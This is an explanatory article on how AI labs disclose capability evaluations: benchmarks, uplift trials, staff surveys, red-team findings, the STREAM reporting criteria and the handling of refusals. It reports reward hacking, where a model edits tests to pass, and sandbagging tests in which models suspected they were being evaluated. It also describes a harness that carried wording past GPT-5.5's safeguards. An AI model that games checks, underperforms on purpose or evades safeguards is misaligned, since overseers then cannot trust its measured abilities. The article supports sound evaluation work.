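# Disclosing AI capability evaluation results: benchmarks, uplift studies, staff surveys and red-team findings

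## What are labs being asked to disclose, and to whom?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their large AI models before release. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for example whether it can break into a computer network or guide a beginner through a biology experiment. Separate tests measure whether a model tends to do harmful things of its own accord. Developers usually publish some of their results in a system card, also called a model card or model report, which describes a model's tests and safety measures. System cards often give little detail on how the company reached those results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Many researchers and lawmakers want companies to share enough for outsiders to check their safety claims.

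### Four kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so testers can compare many models on the same questions. One might ask a model to find the mistake in each of 100 faulty laboratory protocols. A score of 83 would measure how often the model solves problems of that type, and readers could compare it with the score of last year's model. It would not measure whether the model helps a person make more progress in a real laboratory.

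An uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with an AI model than without it. The usual design is a randomized controlled trial (RCT), which assigns participants to groups at random so that researchers can attribute a difference in results to the model. For example, beginners might attempt a laboratory task, half of them with the model and half with only a search engine. Such trials have been rare. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) credits only the top-ranked company with trials of biological risk on human participants.

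In staff surveys, a developer's employees estimate how much a model helps them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, treated those answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little effort in informal polls and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. Still, surveys can give an early hint about internal deployment, a laboratory's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it has released the model. This is useful because outsiders cannot run a benchmark on a model they have no access to.

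In red-teaming, skilled people or programs search for a model's dangerous abilities or for failures in its safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitors meant to stop harmful use. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) reports that red-teamers tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could buy certain chemical compounds. One success shows that a determined person can get a dangerous result, but a failure is much weaker evidence that nobody can, because someone with more skill or time might still succeed. OpenAI uses "red teaming" more narrowly, for stress tests of specific safeguards, and uses "subject-matter expert probing" for sessions in which specialists try out a model and report on its abilities by survey.

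### Why outsiders want more than the score

The developer typically chooses the test, runs it, interprets the result and decides whether to release the model. In Transformer's 2025 article *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said AI companies "kind of both do the homework and grade the homework."

As an example of what goes wrong, the same article describes how OpenAI tested o1-preview for biological risk. The company used multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for the real concern, practical help with a weapon. An independent analyst praised OpenAI for publishing the results at all, but could not tell from them whether the model met the company's own definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. The results came without an argument connecting the score to the conclusion.

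Another problem is that a low score may understate what a model can do. Results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training and computing budget, and on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step made it significantly better. Anyone who tested it before then would have underrated it in good faith. So a developer who claims that a model cannot do something has to show how hard the testers tried to get the model to do it.

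*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on openness, found that companies run a wide range of evaluations on their main models but often disclose little about the methods, which makes the evaluations less useful to outsiders. Outside testing does not necessarily fix this. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement at Google DeepMind in which outside groups chose their own methods, but the company's experts rated the severity of the outputs and wrote the reports.

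Access to more of the evidence can change how a reader judges a lab's safety claims. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument using non-public material and, in the original version of its review, judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The risk may well have been low even so, but someone who had only the public report would have had less evidence for judging the argument.

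### How the request developed

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (Shevlane et al., 2023), whose authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, is an early and fairly complete version of the proposal. It separates forms of reporting by purpose. In an incident report, a developer tells other developers, third parties or regulators about a worrying evaluation result, so that other developers can avoid training a similar system. A regulator could then keep a list of high-risk or banned training methods. A pre-deployment risk assessment contains the evaluation results and the developer's reasons for thinking release is safe, which auditors, researchers, regulators or the public can criticise before the release. Scientific reporting presents a result in a way that encourages further research, as early findings of gender and racial bias in models did. The paper also proposes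 educational demonstrations, such as videos, for policymakers and others who will not read a technical report.

They also see dangers in disclosure. A published result can spur a weapons programme by showing that something is possible, and they recall the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Other developers could train models on a released set of dangerous test questions, and elicitation techniques work just as well for people with bad intentions.

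The Transformer article appeared in 2025, after Google and OpenAI had released system cards late or not at all, and it listed what experts wanted from the companies. At the top of the list was enough concrete information about capabilities, "including benchmark results, survey data, forecasts and red-teaming results", for external experts to evaluate the safety claims. The article does not specify whose surveys it means. Forecasts are a developer's projections of what its models will be able to do. The experts also wanted detailed risk projections with plans for limiting the risks, and protection for whistleblowers. Wildeford asked companies to disclose new capabilities sooner after noticing them, to give the public time to prepare.

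The article warns that this will get harder as safety cases come to need stronger tests, "such as expensive uplift studies". A lab can report a multiple-choice test quickly, but a human trial takes money and participants, and fewer organisations can repeat it to check the result.

In September 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, asked for still more disclosure in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's report and form their own view without having to trust the evaluator's judgement on hard scientific questions, though they would still trust it not to lie. A few weeks later, however, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.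 It said it would give evaluators deep access instead.

A commenter on the Transformer article complained that "we need transparency" was becoming a mantra, and asked how labs could safely share capability evaluations with each other. The safety of sharing depends largely on who receives which information.

### Four recipients and one invented result

Suppose an AI lab recruits 80 people without laboratory training and asks each of them to plan a harmless procedure that stands in for one step in making a dangerous pathogen. It randomly assigns 40 of them to use an unreleased model with its safeguards off and the other 40 to use only a search engine. In the model group 24 people (60%) succeed, compared with 10 (25%) in the search engine group. The difference is 35 percentage points, but because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 15 to 55 points. Later,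 a red-teamer turns the safeguards on and finds a wording that gets a dangerous question past them.

Two published schemes help to divide this up. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, match types of information to governments, other developers and independent experts, with an appendix on biology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts biology results into public, trusted-network and private tiers in Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Applied to the invented study, they suggest something like this:

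| Recipient | What it might receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, the design of the trial, the participants' background, the two success rates with their uncertainty, and the study's limits |
| Outside evaluators, under confidentiality | The above, plus the full threat scenario, the task and scoring guide, the elicitation methods and a detailed analysis |
| Regulators | The above, plus the biology data used in training, the release plan and the wording that beat the safeguards |
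| Other laboratories | The evidence of a dangerous capability and a description of the safeguards; the successful wording once the developer has fixed the flaw; nothing on how it trained the model |

The schemes differ on some recipients. Kolt and colleagues do not treat the general public as a separate audience, and they would send details of evaluation methods and fine-tuning to rival developers as well as to governments. The Forum is more cautious about uplift studies and would keep their methods within trusted networks or fully private.

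Public disclosure can also shrink when a result shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold. In that case, the Forum's brief allows researchers to keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall risk level. It also reports that some experts think a claim that a model *cannot* do something calls for more openness than usual. Both positions make sense for security, but together they mean that the public would see the most evidence when the news is good, and that a vague report could indicate either danger or poor reporting.

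When evaluation results are made public, outside scientists can look for mistakes and try to replicate the work, and biosecurity specialists can start on defences. Cotra adds that outsiders could be harmed by a catastrophe but gain far less than company employees do from faster AI development, so they are likely to weigh safety and speed differently. Outsiders can also judge whether an evaluator investigated well or was too friendly to the company, which is very hard to do if the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

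Outside evaluators who accept confidentiality can examine material that a company will not publish. Some now work inside the laboratory, including METR staff, to whom Anthropic gave employee-level access in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. In the invented case, outside evaluators could check whether the stand-in task resembles the dangerous one. The public could not, and would have to rely on the evaluators' judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Evaluators also need time, often at least 20 business days for an independent evaluation, according to a standard that several of them have adopted. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities,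 had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release, NPR reports.

Regulators are the only recipients who might be able to compel anything. Kolt and colleagues imagine national-security experts in government responding to a report of a new biological capability with further tests or new controls. They want any such body to have secure systems, technical competence, legal authority and independence, a combination they concede governments still have to build. They also suggest sending the most dangerous findings to only some agencies. Companies' promises to governments have been weak. Google DeepMind's framework says the company will "aim to share" information, possibly including evaluation designs and results, if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found this language fairly vague. The Frontier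 Model Forum (2026) describes voluntary briefings in which a developer might tell an agency about a novel capability or preliminary red-team findings.

Other laboratories could use the invented result to run the same test on their own models and try the same wording on their own filters. Kolt and colleagues would admit only developers who contribute information themselves. Shevlane and colleagues worry that, because dangerous capabilities tend to rise with general ability, a rival may learn from the result that it is falling behind and cut safety work to catch up. They suggest reporting only that a model has passed a high threshold and holding back the details until deployment.

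It is hard to tell how much of this sharing happens. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025, covering vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced that members had exchanged all three. Its concrete examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past safeguards) and safety protocols. It gives no example of a capability result, and the exchange is confidential. Cotra writes that sharing evidence privately between laboratories has proved very difficult, for social and legal reasons. She adds that researchers at AI companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from published papers, system cards and risk reports, which are seldom detailed enough to be as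 useful as they could be.

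## What must accompany a benchmark score for outsiders to use it?

Outside researchers usually have only the system card to go on, and a percentage in it means little without a description of the test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what that description should contain in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They wrote the standard for benchmarks on chemical and biological misuse, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and they think many of its points also apply to fields such as cybersecurity. Its 28 criteria all concern how a developer reports a test, so a developer could meet every one with a bad test, though readers would at least be able to see that it was bad.

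### The STREAM criteria

A developer should explain which dangerous ability a test measures and how someone could misuse it. Otherwise readers may take a high score on textbook biology as a sign of danger, or a low one as a sign of safety, when the questions have little to do with making a weapon. The developer should also state which results would rule the ability in or out, because a company that has not done so can decide what counts as worrying after seeing the score. Finally, it should include an example question with a response to show readers how hard the test is.

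*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. One of them, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, shows why an example question matters. It included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps of weaponising them, but readers could not tell whether the questions called for recalling facts or for planning, or whether a good answer was a general summary or a precise technical instruction. A high score would be much more alarming in some of these cases than in others. Reed and colleagues suggest printing a single question, with the dangerous parts blacked out if necessary, and keeping the rest of the test private.

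The report should give the number of questions in the test, their type, the scoring method, and how the grading criteria were written and checked. The number matters because on a 33-question test each question is worth about three percentage points, so a three-point lead over another model may come down to one answer. Errors in the answer key can lower a model's score by causing correct answers to be marked wrong.

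OpenAI's report on its o3 model shows how much the question type matters. It included the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question, on which o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every correct option. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues think the easier version may have reached its ceiling. OpenAI did state which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. Even so, anyone who saw only the two scores of 59% would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

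If a test has written answers, the report should say who or what marked them. If people did, it should describe who they were, how they graded and how often they agreed. If two experts often disagree about whether an answer is right, a difference of a few points between models may reflect who marked which answer. If another AI model did the marking, the report should name that model, list any changes made to it and describe the process. It should also state whether anyone compared the model's marks with those of people or other automated graders, since a lenient automated grader might give credit to fluent answers that make no sense.

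The developer should name the exact version of the model it tested, because it may train the model further and release a more capable one. It should list the safeguards that were active during the test and anything the testers did to get round them. It should also describe the prompts, tools and other techniques in enough detail for readers to judge how hard the testers tried to elicit the model's capabilities.

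STREAM requires representative performance statistics that are clearly labelled as averages or maximums. A model might average 40% over ten attempts at a test and reach 60% on the best of them. The average describes what an ordinary user would get, while the maximum is closer to what a persistent user could get. STREAM also requires the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, so that readers do not mistake luck for improvement. It requires results under other test conditions as well, because if a model scores far better with web search than without it, the tool accounts for part of the score.

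A developer that compares a model's score with human performance should report who the participants were, how it recruited and motivated them, what they scored, and how their test differed from the model's. Without these details, a claim like "better than experts" could rest on a comparison with unmotivated students who had ten minutes and no internet access. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one was not appropriate or feasible, and provide and explain another comparison.

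Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it did somewhat better than its predecessors but not whether any of them were good. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. They acknowledge that the virology comparison unfairly favors the model, because the experts took a harder version of the test than Gemini did.

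The remaining criteria apply to the report as a whole. The developer should explain how the evidence supports its overall conclusion about risk, state what findings would disprove that conclusion, and say whether it registered those conditions in advance. It should predict how models will perform in the near future, since a reassuring result may not stay reassuring for long. It should also state how much time staff had to interpret the results before deployment and describe any notable disagreements about them, so that readers don't mistake a rushed or contested judgement for a settled one.

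When some of these details could help someone build a weapon, McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving them out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publishing a statement from that body.

### How three model reports compared with the standard

Reed and colleagues chose the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because they were among the most detailed at the time. Two analysts assessed most of the benchmarks separately, all three authors settled the disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. The count uses 23 criteria rather than the full 28, apparently because some are alternatives. For example, a test has either human or automated graders, and it either has a human baseline or lacks one.

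At least one of the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full, and for eight of these at least one report met the criterion in full. No report met the other seven. These totals take the best example of each practice from any of the three companies. Individual benchmarks did considerably worse:

| Model report | Benchmark | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols, in an open-ended version | 11 of 20 applicable |
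| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 applicable |
| Claude Opus 4 | Best-reported benchmark | 11 of 23 applicable |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-reported benchmarks | 5 of 19 applicable |

The companies could not have written their reports to fit the standard, because it came out later, and all three assessors had helped to write it. The totals also give every criterion the same weight, so stating the number of questions counts as much as describing the elicitation, although a company that left out the number could find it in a minute in the benchmark's original paper. The companies could copy a good deal from each other. Gemini's report was the only one to give labelled confidence intervals for the virology test, but it lacked the human scores that the other two reports gave.

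The seven unmet criteria are harder to dismiss. None of the reports contained an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the company would have abandoned its conclusion about what the model could do. Without those conditions, even a reader who knows a great deal about the test can't tell whether a higher score would have changed the company's conclusion.

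Critics made similar complaints in 2025. McCaslin and colleagues cite several, including an article by Ho and Berg for the research group Epoch AI on how companies communicate their results to the public. Some reports described models as above the human average without defining which humans they meant. Others gave results only for models with safeguards in place, which can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once someone bypasses them. Similarly, an analyst could not connect OpenAI's scores for o1-preview to the company's own definition of high risk.

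Later reporting has only partly addressed these complaints. METR (2026) contributed a section to the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic published in September 2026. The section concerns AI research, not biology, but several STREAM criteria still apply to it. METR stated that it wanted to find out whether the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It listed its five tasks, including a restricted version of a public AI research contest and a dataset for testing conceptual reasoning. It had access to the model through an API for 10 business days.

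METR also disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. None of the 28 criteria covers this, although it affects how much weight a reader should put on the wording. METR wrote that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Readers can learn from METR's section what it was looking for and how long it had, but not whether the model crossed any of those thresholds. Earlier in the year, METR judged that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, which is another reason to doubt that developers have solved the problem.

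### A worked example: what to do with refusals

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. The model refuses to answer 30, gets 45 right and 25 wrong. Experts who took the same test averaged 55%, and the developer had announced beforehand that a score below the experts' average would rule out expert-level ability.

The score depends on how the developer counts the refusals. The last column shows the sampling error, which arises because another set of similar questions would give a slightly different score. For a score p on n questions, the usual approximation of the 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

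| Treatment of the 30 refusals | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 45 of 100, or 45% | 35% to 55% |
| Leave them out | 45 of 70, or 64% | 53% to 76% |
| Count them all as right, as an upper limit | 75 of 100, or 75% | 67% to 83% |

A developer who counted refusals as wrong could report a score of 45% with an upper limit of 54.8%, just below the experts' average. The arithmetic would be correct and the result would look careful, but it would not show that the model lacks expert-level ability. The model would have matched the experts if it had correctly answered only 10 of the 30 questions it refused, a success rate of 33%, which is about half its rate on the questions it did answer.

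The score also doesn't support the opposite claim, that the model is better than the experts. The interval around 64% starts at 53%, which is below the experts' score. The model may also have refused the hardest questions, in which case 64% overstates its ability. The experts' score has sampling error too. If it is based on 100 answers, and the two sets of answers are independent, the interval around the model's nine-point lead runs from about 6 points behind to 24 points ahead.

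The score shows only that someone who put these questions directly to the model, with its safeguards on, got a correct answer 45 times in 100. This is not strong evidence in favour of the safeguards, and it doesn't show what would happen if the person rephrased the 30 refused questions. To learn what the model can do, the developer would have to repeat the test on a version that does not refuse. If the developer cannot do that, it should at least print the number of refusals beside the score.

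Missing answers also make ordinary commercial benchmarks hard to interpret. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* describes a November 2026 comparison in which OpenAI put its new model 5.5 percentage points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. OpenAI's score covered all 122 tasks, but Anthropic's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine that used a fallback model. Counting those nine as zeros would have lowered Fable's average by about 7% and widened OpenAI's lead, while full marks on all nine would have narrowed it. Readers can work this out only because both task counts were published.

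### Matching the test setup to the claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) asks evaluators to report problems such as refusals. It covers some of the same ground as STREAM but pays more attention to AI agents, which use tools and work through a task over many steps. The harness can determine whether these systems show an ability at all. For example, a model might finish a long task only if the harness saves its progress and retries failed actions. OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to state what kind of claim they are making and choose a harness that suits it.

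Evaluators who claim to show what a model can do when testers try hard to elicit its abilities should use the strongest setup that a capable user might reasonably build. On OpenAI's simulated computer networks, for example, GPT-5.5 did better with a harness that condensed earlier parts of the work so that the model could keep track of what mattered, and a test without this feature would have understated what it could do. Evaluators should report the tools, the guidance on elicitation, the effort and cost allowed, and why they think the setup is realistic. If the score is still climbing when the computing budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

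To show that one model is better than another, evaluators should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for both, and either the same harness or a standard set of harnesses chosen in advance. This makes the comparison fair but may understate either model's ability, because neither is run with the harness that suits it best. A score from a shared harness can therefore show that this year's model beats last year's and still be poor evidence that this year's model is incapable of something dangerous.

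To support a claim that safeguards hold, testers should attack them as hard as the relevant adversary would. The UK government's AI Security Institute found wording that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on all the harmful cyber questions OpenAI had supplied. Its experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build a harness that inserted this wording automatically and kept it in place over a long exchange. Testers who typed in one question at a time could have missed how serious the flaw was. OpenAI adds that testers can also make an attack too strong, by allowing a budget that no real attacker would have.

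OpenAI says it now gives outside evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex. OpenAI has an interest here, because it would be setting part of the method for testing its own models. But stronger elicitation generally produces higher scores on dangerous abilities, which makes it harder for a company to claim that a model is harmless. The playbook doesn't cover tests of whether a model tends to misbehave, because it is less clear how the choice of harness affects them.

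### Checking what produced the score

Even with the right harness, a score may not measure what the evaluator thinks it does. In reward hacking, a model gets credit through a shortcut in the task or the scoring program without doing the work. For example, a coding agent might change the tests that check its code instead of fixing the code.

METR found a large effect of this kind when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about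 6 hours when METR stopped counting them.

The correction cut the estimate by more than half, from 13 hours to 6. If time horizons double about every four months, which is close to the recent pace, that difference equals four to five months of progress. The correction depends on people's judgement of which shortcuts were illegitimate, so OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on those decisions. Without this information, outsiders could not tell how strict METR had been in reaching the 6-hour figure, and would have no reason to suspect that the 13-hour figure included illegitimate successes.

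Contamination can also inflate a score. A model may succeed by recalling questions or answers from its training data or, if it has web access, by looking them up. OpenAI therefore prefers private or newly written tasks, and suggests testing whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. Keeping tasks private conflicts somewhat with openness, because the tests that outsiders can inspect most easily are also the most likely to end up in a future model's training data. Publishing a sample question, as STREAM requires, reveals only a little of the test.

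Broken tasks usually lower the score. A task might lack a necessary file, have a wrong answer in its key, or depend on an unreliable tool. If 10 of 100 tasks are impossible, a perfect model scores 90%, and a developer could mistake the missing 10 points for a limit on the model's abilities. Some broken tasks raise the score instead, as when testers leave the correct solution in a folder the model can open.

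The hardest problem to rule out is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for this by leading it to understand that a high score might cause its developer to block its deployment or train the knowledge out of it. The model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third. However, in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment. Apollo found no such signs in the comparison samples. The high scores may mean that GPT-5.5 had no inclination to underperform, or that it answered honestly because it recognised what Apollo was testing.

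Such recognition seems to be getting more common. A November 2026 study by Girit, Hariharan and Shor, listed in METR's *Notes*, compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models are getting better at telling the two apart. The models often noticed that the surroundings looked fake or that the task was a trap. In principle, a model with this ability could behave well on alignment tests and hold back on capability tests. The study does not show that any model does so, but its finding makes a good result on a sandbagging test less reassuring and is a reason to let evaluators read a model's reasoning as well as its answers. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo have had that access in its evaluations since GPT-5.

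### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

A benchmark also needs tasks that the best models still fail, because testers can learn little about a model's limits if it passes nearly everything. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range. At one doubling every four months, that gap represents more than a year of progress. A reader who sees only the central estimate will think it is much more precise than it is.

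METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set as nearly saturated, meaning that models already solved almost all of it. METR (2026) also acknowledged that the January update slightly altered the quantity it was estimating, because it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, and that it needed to define more clearly which kinds of task the time horizon covers. It re-evaluated models on the new set, which OpenAI considers good practice. Otherwise, readers might have mistaken a change in the test for a change in the models.

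A larger revision followed on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's evidence on publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The figures that circulated came mostly through the press. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays reporting by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

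METR still compares models with people on a large set of tasks, but it has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes the human times for the longest additions as estimates. Using estimates is understandable because having people work for weeks on a test is slow, but any error in them directly affects the time horizon.

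The open-ended tasks are meant to measure judgement, which matters for automating AI research. Developers have trained models heavily on problems that a program can check, such as whether code runs or a proof holds, but a program cannot easily check whether someone has chosen a promising line of research. METR therefore asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

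Press accounts differ somewhat on how far models fell short. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on work that depends on judgement. A design might score just above METR's bar and still be of no practical use to METR's staff. If so, the result depends heavily on where METR set the bar and who did the scoring, details that STREAM requires for any test with human graders. Matt Putz, one of the contributors to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was not surprised that the models fell short, welcomed the new tasks but said that much more work was needed.

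Success on a benchmark may also be a poor guide to success in daily work. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did worse on tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original, more easily checked tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam estimates that models can complete real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. By his estimate, the time horizons others have projected from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

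These ratios probably exaggerate the disagreement. The benchmark side is extrapolated from a general index of model ability, not measured by METR, and Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The two sides also compare models with different people. METR's task lengths reflect a generally skilled programmer, and by the estimate Naam cites, a specialist in the field might need as little as a tenth of the time. That difference alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real work, which tests with clear right answers tend to leave out.

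## What does an uplift study show that a benchmark cannot?

A benchmark tests the model alone, but someone who wants to misuse a model has to ask it the right questions, notice when its answers are wrong and carry out its advice. An uplift study measures what people achieve with the model, so it takes these difficulties into account.

Benchmarks and uplift studies can support different conclusions about the same model. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. That summer, in a real laboratory, beginners with access to o3 and other leading models completed a set of virology-related tasks no more often than beginners who had only the internet.

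Companies and researchers use the word "uplift" loosely. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, found that some organisations apply it to any improvement in human performance and others only to assistance with harmful tasks, while OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) uses it for changes in benchmark scores, with a warning that these changes do not measure human ability. A reader who sees the word in a system card therefore cannot tell from it alone whether people took part in the test.

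### How researchers design a trial

Researchers first choose a threat model, a description of who might cause harm and how. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examines the threat from a beginner who has a laboratory but no expert to ask, and who wants to make a virus from its known genetic sequence. Asking volunteers to make a dangerous virus would be unethical, so participants in the trial, which was run at the research organisation Active Site, practised the same skills on harmless materials.

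An uplift study's threat model limits what its result can show. An expert interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to a weapon does not rule out uplift on the routes nobody studied. A trial with beginners is also weak evidence of whether a model could help trained biologists design something new. METR expects uplift for experts to be much harder to test, because experts are harder to recruit and success in novel research is harder to define.

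The participants should resemble the people in the threat model, but researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they use volunteers with different motives. Hong and colleagues accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Of the 153 they enrolled, about four-fifths were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. Those who took a test of nonverbal reasoning averaged about 115, where 100 is the norm, so they may have learned faster than most beginners.

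The control group should have everything the model group has except the model. In Active Site's study, 77 people had AI models and the internet, and 76 had the internet with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. This comparison shows how much the models add to a search engine. A company about to release a new model may care more about how much that model adds to the ones people already use, which could be far less. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend a third condition in which the model does the task alone, because a participant might hand in the model's finished answer. This works for written plans but not for physical tasks.

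Researchers also have to keep the same model version throughout and decide which safeguards to leave on, because refusals can hide a model's ability in an uplift study as they can in a benchmark. Hong and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Participants could switch between models. GPT-5 became available partway through the study, and Claude Opus 4.1 only days before the end. The result therefore applies to the best models of summer 2025 as a group rather than to any one model.

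Participants' skill with AI matters too. Everyone in the trial took a four-hour course on using AI models before random assignment, so that neither group started with an advantage. The course used no examples from the study.

The primary endpoint is the outcome that researchers name in advance as the main test. Here it was completing three tasks: keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assembling two rings of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Each task had a physical criterion. For example, the DNA had to match a reference sequence, apart from a few permitted variants.

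Finally, researchers should preregister the trial by filing the endpoint and planned analysis with a registry before they can see the results. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it started and the detailed statistical plan before they learned who was in which group. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers also counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not finishing. Otherwise, a group could look better because its weakest members had left.

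### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift can mean the difference between two success rates or the ratio of one to the other. In the invented trial described earlier, 60% of the model group and 25% of the control group succeeded, which is a difference of 35 percentage points and a ratio of 2.4. If the rates were 4.8% and 2%, the ratio would still be 2.4, but the difference would be only 2.8 points. Among 1,000 people who tried, the model would add 350 successes in the first case and 28 in the second.

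A company that reported only the ratio of the success rates with and without its model could alarm readers by saying that the model more than doubles the chance of success, even if nearly everyone still fails. But a difference of three percentage points could matter a great deal if one success is enough to start an epidemic. Readers need both success rates so that they can calculate the ratio and the difference themselves.

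Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio U = HAI/H, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. They think it allows comparisons between studies that measure different things, because it has no units. Such comparisons work less well with marks on a scoring guide than with success rates. If people average 30 marks without AI and 60 with it, the ratio is 2. If everyone got 20 extra marks for something easy, the averages would be 50 and 80 and the ratio would fall to 1.6, although the model would still have added 30 marks.

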